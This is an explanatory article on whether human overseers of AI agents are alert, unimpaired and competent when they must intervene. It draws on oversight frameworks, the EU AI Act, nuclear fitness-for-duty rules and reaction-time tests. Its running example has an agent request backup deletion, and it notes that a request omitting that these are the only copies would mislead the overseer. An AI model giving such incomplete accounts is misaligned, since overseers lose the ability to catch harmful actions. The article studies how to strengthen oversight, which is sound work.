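# Checking that human overseers are fit to supervise AI when they must intervene

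## What it means for an overseer to be fit, and when to check

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person, the overseer, monitors the system and can intervene to stop, override, correct or refuse what it does. Fitness for duty is an older idea, used in nuclear power, aviation and rail. A worker is fit when they are alert, unimpaired and competent enough to do a given job safely at a given time. Those industries have worked for decades on ways to check fitness, and most of the evidence comes from them. Little evidence so far comes from supervising AI systems, although many plans for keeping such systems safe depend on a fit person being there when something goes wrong.

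Suppose a company has an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by operating software itself) look after its customer databases overnight. The agent does routine work on its own but needs a person's approval for anything irreversible. At 4 a.m. it asks to permanently delete a set of old backups, and an engineer six hours into the night shift clicks "approve". The log records the time, the user name and the click. Nobody can tell from the log alone whether the engineer read the request, was awake enough to understand it, or had fallen into the habit of approving such requests unread, known as approval fatigue.

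To fill that gap, a check would have to establish that the engineer is alert, unimpaired and competent. Alertness is wakefulness and attention to the current task, and it can change within minutes. Being unimpaired means having no temporary loss of ability from any cause, such as a missed night's sleep, alcohol, a sedating cold medicine, fever or acute stress. The two overlap, since sleep loss harms both, but an engineer can be wide awake and drunk. Competence is the skill and knowledge the job requires, which here includes knowing what the backups are for and how the agent tends to go wrong. It usually fades over months, as people who leave a task to automation lose practice, but it can also lapse overnight if the company switches to a different model. A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. For example, a reaction test can't show whether the engineer has ever restored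 a database.

Authority and access are separate from fitness. A rested, sober expert still cannot intervene if their account lacks permission to halt the agent, or if company rules let only a manager refuse a request. An overseer who is authorized but unfit is easier to overlook. Computer systems verify permissions at every log-in, so an organization always has a record that an authorized person was in place, but that record doesn't show whether the person was alert.

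### Fitness among the conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that a person serves that purpose if and only if he or she has causal power, epistemic access, fitting intentions and self-control. Causal power means that the person's actions can change the system or its effects, which a broken stop button would not allow. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognize a risk and the action that would avert it. Having fitting intentions means wanting to avert the risk.

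Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the ability to decide on any course of action open to a person and then follow through. Severe sleep loss, intoxication or a seizure can each take it away, and so can the job itself. If supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering, then on this account the supervisor lacks self-control and the oversight is ineffective, even if they were willing and well informed at the start of the shift. Reflexively hitting a factory robot's stop button still counts as self-controlled, because the person decides to do it, even if in a split second.

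Alertness and freedom from impairment fall mostly under self-control. Sterz and colleagues note that a person often needs self-control before they can gain knowledge or use power, and seldom the other way round. In their overview of what helps and hinders oversight, exhaustion counts against self-control, epistemic access and fitting intentions, but not causal power. These assignments rest on argument, and they say some still need considerable empirical work. They do not list competence among the four conditions because it works through them: a competent person is more likely to acquire the relevant knowledge, keep self-control and use their power well. It still makes sense to check competence separately, because the methods for testing it are different.

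Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. If the engineer in the 4 a.m. log was too exhausted to have self-control, then they were not morally responsible at that moment, even though the log lists them as the responsible party. Responsibility may instead lie with the company, provided that it knew how its night shifts were staffed and could have staffed them differently. An engineer who chose to drink before the shift is surely still responsible for that choice, and Sterz and colleagues warn against treating their definition as a blueprint for legal liability. Still, employers have a reason to check fitness that has nothing to do with catching out staff, because without a check nobody can tell whether the person who signed the log was responsible.

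A later framework, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), divides the overseer's work into monitoring and intervention, which makes it easier to see where a fitness check could help. It treats monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence warrants acting. For monitoring to succeed, the right information must be available, and the overseer must detect the relevant cues in it and interpret them correctly. Intervention has two preconditions. One is oversight capability, which includes authority, skill, willingness to act, coordination with colleagues and situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing, why, and what is likely to happen next). The other is feasibility, which means that some available action would address the risk in time and with acceptable drawbacks.

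In the backups example, if the agent's request omits the fact that these are the only copies, the information is unavailable, and even a well-rested engineer would approve. If the request states that fact in its ninth line, detecting it depends heavily on alertness. Understanding what it implies takes competence and some of the mental sharpness that impairment removes. Refusing takes authority and willingness, and organizations can erode that willingness without meaning to. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers who must file a report after each override may stop overriding when they doubt they can justify it. Fitness checks therefore bear on detection, interpretation and part of capability, but they cannot fix a badly written request or overseers' fear of refusing.

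They also matter more when oversight happens in real time. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, where a person can halt or override single outputs before harm occurs, from slower work such as reviewing a system's aggregate behavior over weeks. A tired analyst who misreads a monthly trend can often check it again the next morning, but an engineer who fails to stop an irreversible deletion can't correct the mistake later.

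### Two ways that attention fails

Research on attention in monitoring jobs goes back to the Second World War, when radar operators on anti-submarine patrols were missing faint echoes towards the end of their watches. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in the laboratory and reported the results in 1948. Volunteers from the armed forces sat alone for two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step every second. At irregular intervals the pointer jumped two steps, and the volunteer had to press a key. They missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals over time the vigilance decrement. In these healthy volunteers, most of it occurred within the first hour.

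The closest match to Mackworth's clock test in AI oversight is an overseer who watches an agent's running log or a wall of dashboards and must notice, unprompted, that something is wrong. Gaube and colleagues count long periods of passive monitoring among the central difficulties of AI oversight because people are poor at sustaining vigilance. The match is looser for the engineer in the example, who only has to judge a decision because the agent's request signals that one is due. A misleading line in a deletion plan is also a far richer signal than a jumping pointer, so Mackworth's percentages cannot serve as estimates for such work.

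The engineer who answers requests is more exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Drawing on earlier human factors research, Sterz and colleagues explain that this bias is especially likely when a system works reliably, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing bad follows for some time, they may fall into "learned carelessness". An overseer who has seen an agent make 400 sound requests in a row learns to expect the 401st to be sound too. A rested, sober and quick-reacting engineer can have this bias at full strength and still pass a test of alertness.

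### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

Several countries, including Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa, already require some human involvement in AI-driven decisions (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*). The European Union's AI Act is more specific and requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These systems either serve a sensitive purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring, or belong to products, such as medical devices, that are covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. An agent that tidies a company's own databases would probably fall outside both groups.

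Article 14 mainly sets duties for the provider, the firm that develops the system. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system so that overseers are "enabled", as appropriate and proportionate, to do five things: understand its capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state. Article 26(2) covers the deployer, the organization that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

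Neither article prescribes a test of the overseer's state on the day. A hospital could put a trained and authorized radiologist on oversight duty after 22 hours awake and still satisfy the wording of Article 26(2). A lawyer might argue that the Act implies a stricter standard, because "necessary support" includes rest or because oversight by an exhausted person is not the effective oversight at which Article 14 aims. Other law, such as that on working time, also applies. Sterz and colleagues find it odd that the Act singles out automation bias when exhaustion, motivation and many other biases would need attention too. The nearest thing to a safeguard against a single unfit overseer is a rule for remote biometric identification, under which at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it (with exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum).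 It is less likely that two people are both unfit than that one is, but the rule doesn't require a check of either person's state.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026 better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I systems to 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates, so as of December 2026 neither article binds anyone yet. Systems already on the market by those dates come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

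The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it loosened some related rules. The Commission may now limit Article 14 for certain regulated products where sector law protects people equally well. The Act's general duty on AI literacy, which covers staff who use AI of any kind, no longer requires employers to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stricter competence requirement in Article 26(2) still applies, but the change suggests that the legislature is reluctant to require testing of individuals.

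Technical standards could in principle supply the missing detail, since a system that conforms to an official European standard is presumed to comply. prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight, was still a draft when Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), referred to it in its guidance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management.

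Langer and colleagues describe two extremes for showing compliance. One is a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm that the overseer has been told about automation bias, has had training and has a stop button. This is cheap and quick, but an organization can pass even if its overseers catch no faulty outputs. The other is empirical testing, in which overseers supervise the system for a set time while investigators record whether they detect faulty outputs, step in when they should and override the decisions that need overriding. Such tests measure what the law is meant to secure, but they require people trained in experimental methods, and their results may not transfer from one workplace to another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat them, whether after every system update or every change of staff. Langer and colleagues favor some combination, for example an empirical test wherever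 the checklist leaves the answer unclear. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant after the fact.

Their contrast concerns the arrangement as a whole and leaves open whether an individual overseer is fit at a given moment. Suppose a company runs an excellent trial in March and finds that its engineers catch 95 percent of harmful requests. The trial shows what those engineers can do in the state they were in that day, but it is poor evidence about how one of them would perform at 4 a.m. in November with a fever. A checklist could help a little (Langer and colleagues mention a maximum duration for oversight tasks as a possible item), but the company would still have to check the engineer that night to know what state they were in.

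### Before the shift, during it, or at the intervention

A check before the shift can keep an unfit person away from the controls before anything depends on them, and it leaves time to find a replacement. But the result may be out of date when the person has to intervene. If an engineer passes at 10 p.m. and the agent's request arrives at 4 a.m., the result is six hours old, and the engineer must respond during the part of the night when the body clock makes most people sleepiest. How long a result stays valid depends on what was tested. Someone who is sober at 10 p.m. and drinks nothing afterwards will be sober at 4 a.m. A skill test result may hold for months if neither the job nor the system changes. A pass for alertness could lose much of its value within an hour of dull monitoring, judging by Mackworth's volunteers.

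Short tests at intervals during the shift, or sensors that run continuously, can detect such a decline. The tests interrupt the work, and the sensors put the worker under surveillance. In Europe the sensors also raise a legal question, because the AI Act restricts AI systems that infer people's emotions but allows systems that infer physical states such as fatigue. Langer and colleagues ask which rule applies when fatigue is a symptom of depression rather than the result of a lack of sleep.

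A check at the intervention itself tests overseers when their fitness matters most. Before the "approve" button works, the engineer might have to complete a brief reaction test or answer a question about what the deletion will destroy. This is feasible only where the decision can wait. Deleting backups can wait five minutes, but a remote driver with a pedestrian in view has no time for a test. It seems sensible to require the check before approving but never before stopping, at least where stopping leaves the system in a safe state, because a drowsy person who halts an agent unnecessarily usually does less harm than one who lets it proceed. Timing matters most for on-call staff, because an engineer just woken by a pager has not passed a pre-shift check and can stay groggy for tens of minutes.

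This late check works when the system asks the overseer to intervene. But if the overseer is supposed to notice trouble unprompted and doesn't, there is no intervention and so no test. Anyone who relies on overseers to watch for trouble, as well as respond to requests, needs some way to check them while they watch.

### Four terms for a check's successes and mistakes

No matter when it takes place, a check will wrongly pass or fail some people. The terms for these errors come from medical testing, where a "positive" result means that the test has found the problem. Here the problem is unfitness, so a false positive is a fit overseer who fails the check, and a false negative is an unfit overseer who passes. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

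| | Check fails them | Check passes them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 unfit overseers | 16 (correct) | 4 (false negatives) |
| 100 fit overseers | 10 (false positives) | 90 (correct) |

Sensitivity is the share of unfit people who fail the check, here 16 out of 20, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of fit people who pass, here 90 out of 100, or 90 percent. The chance that a person who fails is really unfit, called the predictive value of a fail, depends on both figures and on how common unfitness is among the people who take the check.

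To calculate either figure, someone must first decide who counts as impaired. For alcohol, the legal limit on blood concentration defines this. Fatigue has no such limit, so researchers often keep volunteers awake all night and count them as the impaired group. The resulting sensitivity measures how well a test separates rested volunteers from sleepless ones. But an employer wants to separate engineers who would catch a bad deletion request from those who would miss it, and that requires measuring how much sleep loss it takes before people start to miss such requests.

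## Fitness-for-duty programs: work-hour limits, self-reports and supervisor checks

The US nuclear industry relies on several safeguards rather than a single test of whether a worker is fit. Its fitness-for-duty rules, Part 26 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 26), require power plants to combine drug and alcohol tests, observation by colleagues, limits on working hours, workers' own reports of fatigue and assessments by supervisors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, enforces the rules. In a proposal to amend Part 26, the NRC (2026) describes the aim as reasonable assurance that workers are trustworthy, reliable and free of impairment from any cause.

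Control-room operators are a fair comparison for AI overseers because they spend most of a shift monitoring automatic systems that are working normally, but must act correctly on the rare occasion when one is not. The comparison is limited because operators work as a crew, on a guarded site, after years of training on one plant.

### Asleep at Peach Bottom

On 24 March 1987 the NRC received a report that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping in the control room. A week later the NRC ordered the one reactor still running to shut down within 36 hours (*Information Notice No. 87-21*, 1987). The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* reported that sleeping on the night shift had gone on for at least five months and that supervisors slept too. On at least two occasions, three of the four people responsible for running the plant were asleep at the same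 time, according to NRC testimony cited in the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The same article reported that the shutdown cost the company about $250 million.

Four people in one room can wake each other as long as one of them stays awake. If each slept for 5 percent of a 12-hour shift, independently of the rest, three or more would be asleep together for about 20 seconds. At Peach Bottom the lapses were plainly not independent, because the crew worked the same dull night hours and shared a habit of dozing that their supervisors tolerated. A second overseer therefore adds much less protection than this calculation suggests if both work in a place where dozing is normal.

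The NRC blamed management as well as the crew. It proposed fining the company $1.25 million and told it that all levels of plant management "either knew or should have known", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. It also fined 33 current or former operators between $500 and $1,000 each, the first such penalties on individuals. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) lists both the operators' inattention and management's failure to identify and correct the problem.

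The first version of Part 26 followed in 1989, but it dealt mainly with drugs and alcohol. The NRC did not add detailed, binding rules on fatigue until 2008. In 2007, staff had again slept on duty, and the NRC responded far more gently than it had in 1987. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* finds this difference hard to explain.

### Drug tests and watchful colleagues

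A hypothetical plant operator works nights, from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. She had to pass a drug and alcohol test before she first entered the plant. She must take another if her behavior raises suspicion or after certain accidents, and she must take follow-up tests if she has broken the rules before. She is also in a pool for random tests. Each year the plant must carry out at least half as many random tests as there are people in the pool, and anyone tested goes straight back in. At that minimum rate, if the draws are independent, she has about a 39 percent chance of being tested at random at least once in a given year.

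Random drug test results arrive too late to keep an unfit person from the controls that night. Moltzen (2026), in *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations*, describes a licensed operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee who gave a sample on 17 July 2025 and performed reactor duties two days later. The laboratory did not report his result, which showed cocaine metabolites well above the federal cutoff, until 28 July. Cocaine wears off within hours, but its breakdown products stay in urine for days, so the result doesn't show whether he was impaired at work on either date. Random drug testing deters use and finds some users. A breath test for alcohol comes closer to checking present fitness because the result is immediate and reflects current blood alcohol.

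Moltzen reports that 1,174 workers failed these tests in 2025, the most in five years, and that employers caught a record 293 people trying to cheat. Without the number of tests taken, the number of failures is weak evidence about how many people work while impaired.

The program also tests the laboratories that analyze workers' samples. Each quarter a plant must send its laboratory at least ten samples of known content, made to look like samples from workers. The NRC reports that these reveal unsatisfactory work every year, including drug-positive samples that came back negative because laboratory staff had not followed procedure or had used badly mixed reagents. Planting errors in an overseer's work applies the same principle. An organization that buys a fitness check from a vendor could test it by sending in a few people whom it knows to be sleep-deprived.

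Laboratory tests detect only a fixed list of substances, not a fever or a sleepless night, so the program relies on other people in the room to notice these. Everyone in the program must be trained to recognize declining performance, impairment and changes in behavior. If the operator appears impaired, the plant must immediately take her off safety duties, whatever the cause. This is the only check that runs all shift at almost no cost, and it covers causes that nobody thought to test for. It had failed at Peach Bottom because the people best placed to notice the problem were taking part in it.

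### Counting hours

The work-hour limits leave less to anyone's judgment. For an operator on 12-hour shifts, the eCFR's *§ 26.205 Work hours* (the eCFR is the online edition of US federal regulations) sets these:

| Period | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Any 24 hours | No more than 16 hours of work |
| Any 48 hours | No more than 26 hours of work |
| Any 7 days | No more than 72 hours of work |
| Between shifts | A break of at least 10 hours, or 8 when a crew is changing schedules |
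| Any 9 days | At least one break of 34 hours |
| A shift cycle of up to six weeks | An average of 2.5 days off a week, or alternatively no more than 54 hours of work a week on average |

The rules on days off loosen during the first 60 days of an outage, when the reactor is shut down for refueling or repairs and the plant needs far more labor. During that period, operators working on the outage must have three days off in every 15.

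Suppose the operator starts a run of nights at 7 p.m. on Monday after several days off. On Tuesday morning her replacement calls in sick, and she stays until 11 a.m., reaching the 16-hour limit. After the required 10-hour break, she returns at 9 p.m. and works until 7 a.m. on Wednesday. She has now worked 26 hours in 48, which is also the limit. Her employer has complied with every rule in the table. But if she woke at 8 a.m. on Monday and didn't nap, she had been awake for 27 hours when she left the plant on Tuesday, and then had to sleep in the middle of the day, when the body clock makes sleep harder.

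Breaks within a shift count as work unless the operator has a real opportunity to sleep during them. Handing over to the next crew does not have to count. Unscheduled work away from the site, such as answering a technical question by phone, does not have to count either if it totals no more than about 30 minutes in any one break between shifts. Under the rule, an operator who took a 20-minute call at 3 a.m. has still had her 10 hours off. That exemption is tolerable where such calls are rare, but it would be a serious gap for on-call AI overseers, whose work may consist largely of short calls at night.

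A plant can waive the limits in some circumstances, but a supervisor must first assess the worker face to face. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue*, which gives the views of agency staff and is not official guidance, the supervisor must judge whether the worker is fatigued now and whether she will become fatigued during the extra hours.

### Self-declaration and the fatigue assessment

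At 2 a.m. on Wednesday, still within her legal hours, the operator tells her supervisor that she is too tired to work safely. The plant can either give her a break of at least 10 hours or conduct a fatigue assessment to decide whether she may continue.

Her position would be stronger if she were working under a waiver. The NRC's *§ 26.209 Self-declarations* would then require the plant to stop her from performing safety duties at once, or to find immediate relief if other rules require someone at her post. She would need a 10-hour break before resuming those duties, and an assessment could clear her only for other work in the meantime. The stricter rule makes sense because the waiver has already removed one protection.

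The eCFR's *§ 26.203 General provisions* also requires every plant to have written procedures for self-declaration, including the worker's rights and what happens if she disagrees with the assessment. These procedures must describe the disciplinary actions that may follow a fatigue assessment. Employers need some way to deal with a worker who chooses to stay up all night before a shift, but a tired operator who knows that declaring fatigue could lead to discipline has a reason to keep quiet. Even people who mean to be honest often misjudge how sleepy they are.

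The eCFR's *§ 26.211 Fatigue assessments* lists four triggers for a fatigue assessment. One is a self-declaration. Another is "for cause", when someone sees an operator nodding off or otherwise less than alert and reasonably suspects that she is unfit. The plant must also assess the people involved in certain accidents and other events, the same ones that call for drug and alcohol tests. Finally, it must reassess anyone before sending them back to work less than 10 hours after an assessment that followed a self-declaration or an observation.

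Only trained supervisors and fitness-for-duty staff may conduct a fatigue assessment, normally face to face. Someone who noticed that an operator was drowsy may not assess her. Section 26.211 gives no reason, but a likely one is that the observer has already formed an opinion and would tend to confirm it. A separate assessor also protects the operator from a supervisor with a grudge. After an accident, the assessor may not be someone who performed or directed the work, assessed the same people in the 24 hours before the accident, or approved a waiver under which they were working. These restrictions support that explanation because they exclude people with something to defend.

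The assessor must consider acute fatigue (from a long time awake or a bad night), cumulative fatigue (from too little sleep over many days) and the time of day, because alertness varies with the body clock. The operator has to answer truthfully, and the employer may ask only for the personal information needed to assess these factors. For instance, it can ask when she last slept, but not about her marriage unless the answer is relevant to her sleep.

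Under paragraph (d) of the section, the plant may not conclude that she is fit solely because she has kept within the hour limits and had the required breaks. Hours worked are only an indirect sign of fatigue, because they don't reflect how long she slept, whether a sick child woke her or whether she has a sleep disorder. Without this rule, an employer could rely on the timesheet and never check the worker herself.

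Section 26.211 contains no test, score or threshold for judging whether an operator is fit, and according to answers from NRC staff, an assessor needs no training beyond the program's general course. Two competent supervisors could therefore question the same operator at 2 a.m. and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking the rule. The supervisor also has to staff the crew, and may be tempted to find the operator fit if no replacement is available.

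### Predicting alertness from a schedule

Hour limits treat an hour at 3 a.m. like an hour at 3 p.m. Fatigue models take the difference into account. The US Air Force developed one of the best-known programs, the Fatigue Avoidance Scheduling Tool (FAST), in 2000 and 2001 to plan aircrew schedules. It runs on a model by the psychologist Steven Hursh called SAFTE, for Sleep, Activity, Fatigue, and Task Effectiveness. In simplified form, SAFTE predicts performance as a percentage of a well-rested person's best:

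effectiveness = 100 × (R / Rmax) + C + I

R is the level of an imaginary reservoir of sleep, and Rmax is its capacity. The reservoir drains steadily while a person is awake and refills during sleep. C is the effect of the body clock, which is positive for much of the day and strongly negative in the early morning. I is sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, which lowers the score for up to about two hours.

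In the published version of the model, a full reservoir would last four days without sleep. At 4 a.m. on her first night, the operator has been awake for 20 hours and has used about a fifth of it, which lowers the first term from 100 to about 79. The body clock lowers the score by several more points. Planners who use FAST try to keep crews at 90 or above, so the model would flag an ordinary first night shift, hours before she agreed to stay late.

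A study of US freight railroads found evidence that such scores track real risk. Hursh, Raslear and colleagues (2006) examined locomotive crews' work histories for the 30 days before 400 human-caused accidents and 1,000 accidents with other causes. As predicted effectiveness fell, the risk of human-caused accidents rose almost in a straight line (a correlation of −0.93), while the risk of other accidents did not. At scores of 50 or below, human-caused accidents were 65 percent more likely than chance.

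Those figures describe large numbers of crews and do not carry over to a decision about one person. Accidents are so rare that even with a 65 percent higher risk, nearly every shift at such a score would end safely. The railroad study also estimated sleep from the work schedule alone. Even with accurate sleep records, the model's settings describe an average person. People differ widely in how much a short night harms them, and caffeine, illness and sleep disorders add to the differences. Many of these errors cancel out across a hundred workers but not for one person, so the operator at 2 a.m. with a score of 75 may have a true level of 60 or 90.

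Such a model is best used to compare rosters before anyone works them. A company choosing between two night rotations for its AI overseers could use it to predict which would leave the average person more tired at 4 a.m. The model would need to be easy to use, because the Air Force's early attempts to use FAST for daily flight scheduling failed due to an interface built for scientists.

### The changes of 2026

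Part 26 is being revised. A final rule of 30 March 2026 already lets plants licensed under Part 53, a new framework designed for advanced reactors, conduct fatigue assessments remotely if a trained person is physically with the worker.

On 26 June 2026 the NRC proposed extending this option to existing plants, as part of a wider effort to cut regulatory burdens under an executive order by President Trump. It would still require a trained person in the room, who can notice things that a camera misses, such as the smell of alcohol on someone's breath. The proposal would also:

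- halve the random testing rate, from 50 to 25 percent a year, for most employees of plant operators, although licensed reactor operators, security staff, certain supervisors and contractors would stay at 50 percent
- end the annual reports to the NRC on waivers and fatigue management, while plants would go on keeping the records for inspectors
- allow alternative fatigue controls for up to 60 days when a storm or an epidemic, for example, forces staff to stay on site
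- require refresher training every two years instead of every year.

The NRC bases the lower testing rate on about 35 years of data, in which contractors tested positive two to three times as often as plant employees. New York State objects that the agency has offered no substantive analysis of what halving the tests would do, and Moltzen reports that an electrical workers' union has also criticized the change. The Watts Bar case doesn't settle the dispute, since a licensed operator like the one involved would still face the 50 percent rate. The NRC's figures don't show how much the tests themselves keep the positive rate among employees low. Cutting the testing rate from 50 to 25 percent would lower an employee's chance of at least one random test in a year from about 39 to 22 percent.

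These were still proposals in November 2026. The NRC had once hoped to finish that month (NRC, *Rulemaking Activities Planned*, 2026), but by September it expected to publish the final rule on 12 January 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*, 2026). In late October, it completed its first major reactor rule under the order, which concerned the licensing of new designs (gHale, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, 2026).

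The NRC has retired its separate inspection procedure for fitness-for-duty programs and merged the most important parts of it, and of several other procedures, into broader ones, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The NRC says its regional inspectors will still examine a sample of fitness-for-duty work in depth.

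### Does the program reduce fatigue or error?

The NRC describes the waiver record as proof that the work-hour limits succeed in mitigating fatigue, because plants have used few waivers and the number has fallen since the limits took effect in 2009. The decline shows that plants have learned to staff their shifts within the limits, but not that operators sleep more or make fewer mistakes. Concluding that workers are fit because they kept to their hours is the inference that paragraph (d) forbids a plant to make about an individual. It is more defensible for a whole workforce, because shorter hours leave more time for sleep and the railroad data connect schedules with accidents, but it is still indirect.

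Stronger evidence would compare alertness or operating errors before and after 2009, or between plants with stricter and looser schedules. The NRC makes no such comparison in its case for dropping the annual reports. Some of the data exists, because plants must review the performance of certain workers every year, including anyone who averaged more than 54 hours a week, received more than one waiver or underwent a fatigue assessment. The reports the NRC wants to end are how it routinely gets figures on waivers and assessments.

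The effect of the other layers is even harder to isolate. Counts of positive drug tests leave out people deterred by the prospect of a test, and all US plants have the same basic program, so there is no comparison group without it. Part 26 is therefore better evidence that an industry can run such a program for decades than of how much the program improves safety.

### What an organization supervising AI could adopt

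Hour limits would be the easiest part of these programs for an AI company to copy, because its log-in records already contain much of the data. The company would also have to count night-time calls, and it should treat the nuclear figures as upper limits. A nuclear plant may ask an operator to work at most 16 hours in a day, but nobody has shown that a person can review an AI agent's requests well for that long, and Mackworth's volunteers were missing more signals within the first hour.

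Self-declaration and fatigue assessments need no license either, but they do need spare staff. If only one engineer is on duty at 4 a.m., the right to declare oneself unfit is of little use unless someone else can take over or the agent can wait. The assessor should be someone who did not raise the concern and whose project isn't waiting for the agent to finish. A company could adopt paragraph (d) at no cost by writing into its policy that compliance with the roster is never sufficient evidence of fitness.

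Observation by colleagues transfers badly to overseers who work alone at home. The NRC requires a trained person in the room even when the assessor is on video, which suggests it thinks an assessor can miss a lot on camera. But its May 2026 proposal would allow observation by live video and audio at microreactors, according to the law firm Pillsbury. These are small, highly automated plants that may have only a few staff, often in remote places. Some could design their own fitness program if they show that no credible operator error could expose people to more than a set dose of radiation, or that the reactor would stay within that dose after an accident without any action by an operator. AI companies could similarly reserve the strictest checks for overseers whose mistakes nobody can undo.

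Of the fitness-for-duty measures, random drug testing depends most on surrounding institutions. In nuclear power, it relies on a federal mandate, government-certified laboratories, physicians who review the results and the power to bar people from every covered site. Many countries restrict such testing in ordinary workplaces. A team of six overseers would also be too small for the tests to stay unpredictable. The NRC addresses this problem at small reactor sites by pooling workers from several companies under one administrator. AI companies could do the same where the law allows testing.

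An outside regulator is the one layer of oversight that a company cannot create for itself. Managers at Peach Bottom knew, or should have known, that operators were sleeping on duty, yet it continued for months. It stopped after somebody told an agency that had the power to close the plant.

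## Short alertness tests before and during a shift

A supervisor doing one of the NRC's fatigue assessments relies only on questions and personal judgement. A short alertness test would add a measurement. Sleep researchers most often use the psychomotor vigilance test (PVT), a reaction-time test that usually lasts 3 to 10 minutes and is sensitive to sleep loss. David Dinges and John Powell proposed the 10-minute version in 1985. Much of the research behind the PVT comes from Dinges's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, but other laboratories have since found the same basic effect.

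### How the test works

Suppose the engineer from the 4 a.m. example takes the test at the start of the shift. They watch an empty rectangle on a screen. After a random pause, a counter appears inside it and starts counting milliseconds. The engineer presses a button as fast as possible, which stops the counter and displays the reaction time for one second. Then another pause begins, again of random length so that nobody can do well by tapping in rhythm. If the engineer doesn't respond within 30 seconds, the program plays a sound and records a response time of 30 seconds.

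In the 10-minute version, a response that takes 500 milliseconds or more counts as a lapse. A press before the counter appears, or within 100 milliseconds afterward, counts as a false start, because nobody can see and react that fast. The program also calculates mean response speed by dividing 1,000 by each valid reaction time in milliseconds and averaging the results. A person who always took 250 milliseconds would have a speed of 4 responses per second.

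Basner and Dinges (2011), in *Maximizing Sensitivity of the Psychomotor Vigilance Test (PVT) to Sleep Loss*, compared ten ways of scoring the 10-minute test. They used data from 31 people who had stayed awake for 33 hours and 43 people who had spent only four hours in bed on each of five nights. For each measure, they divided the average change from rested to sleep-deprived by the standard deviation of those changes. Measures based on lapses and response speed had the highest ratios, at 1.6 to 1.9 in the group that stayed awake and 0.9 to 1.2 in the group on short nights. Average reaction time, which 40 percent of published PVT papers had reported, had a much lower ratio because a few very long responses can distort it.

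Those long responses are typical of sleepy people. Basner and Dinges favor the theory that a sleep-deprived person's drive to fall asleep competes with the effort to stay awake and briefly overcomes it at unpredictable moments, so near-normal responses alternate with very slow ones. A short test is less likely to catch such a moment, and even severely sleep-deprived people can sometimes perform normally for a few minutes by trying harder.

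But ten minutes is a long time to spend on a test every shift. Basner, Mollicone and Dinges (2011), in *Validity and Sensitivity of a Brief Psychomotor Vigilance Test (PVT-B)*, cut the test to three minutes and shortened the pauses between stimuli to fit more in.

| | 10-minute test | 3-minute test |
|---|---|---|
| Pause before each stimulus | 2 to 10 seconds | 1 to 4 seconds |
| Lapse | 500 milliseconds or more | 355 milliseconds or more |
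| False start | Under 100 milliseconds | Under 100 milliseconds |
| Stimuli in one test, on average | 94 | 62 |

Basner and colleagues chose the 355-millisecond limit after seeing the data, so that lapses would be about as frequent as in the longer test. They warn that the right limit may depend on the hardware. If a company ran the test in a browser on each engineer's own laptop, delays in the screen and touchpad could make a normal response of 330 milliseconds count as a lapse.

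### From reaction times to a pass or a fail

Suppose the engineer's first ten response times on the 3-minute test, in milliseconds, are 240, 262, 255, 410, 271, 88, 298, 249, 1,250 and 266. The 88 is a false start and doesn't count towards speed. The 410 and the 1,250 are lapses, though only the 1,250 would be a lapse on the 10-minute test. The false start and the two lapses make three errors so far.

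The nine valid responses average 389 milliseconds, but without the single response of 1,250 milliseconds they would average 281. One brief loss of attention raises the average by 38 percent. It lowers mean response speed by only about 9 percent, from 3.65 to 3.33 responses per second, which is why Basner and Dinges prefer speed as the measure.

By the end of the test, the engineer has given 62 valid responses, 10 of them lapses, and made 3 false starts, for a total of 13 errors. Under a rule that fails anyone with 12 or more, the engineer fails. Two fewer lapses would have meant a pass. Basner and colleagues also convert the errors into a percentage that is easier to explain to the person taking the test:

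performance score = 100 × (1 − (lapses + false starts) / (valid responses + false starts))

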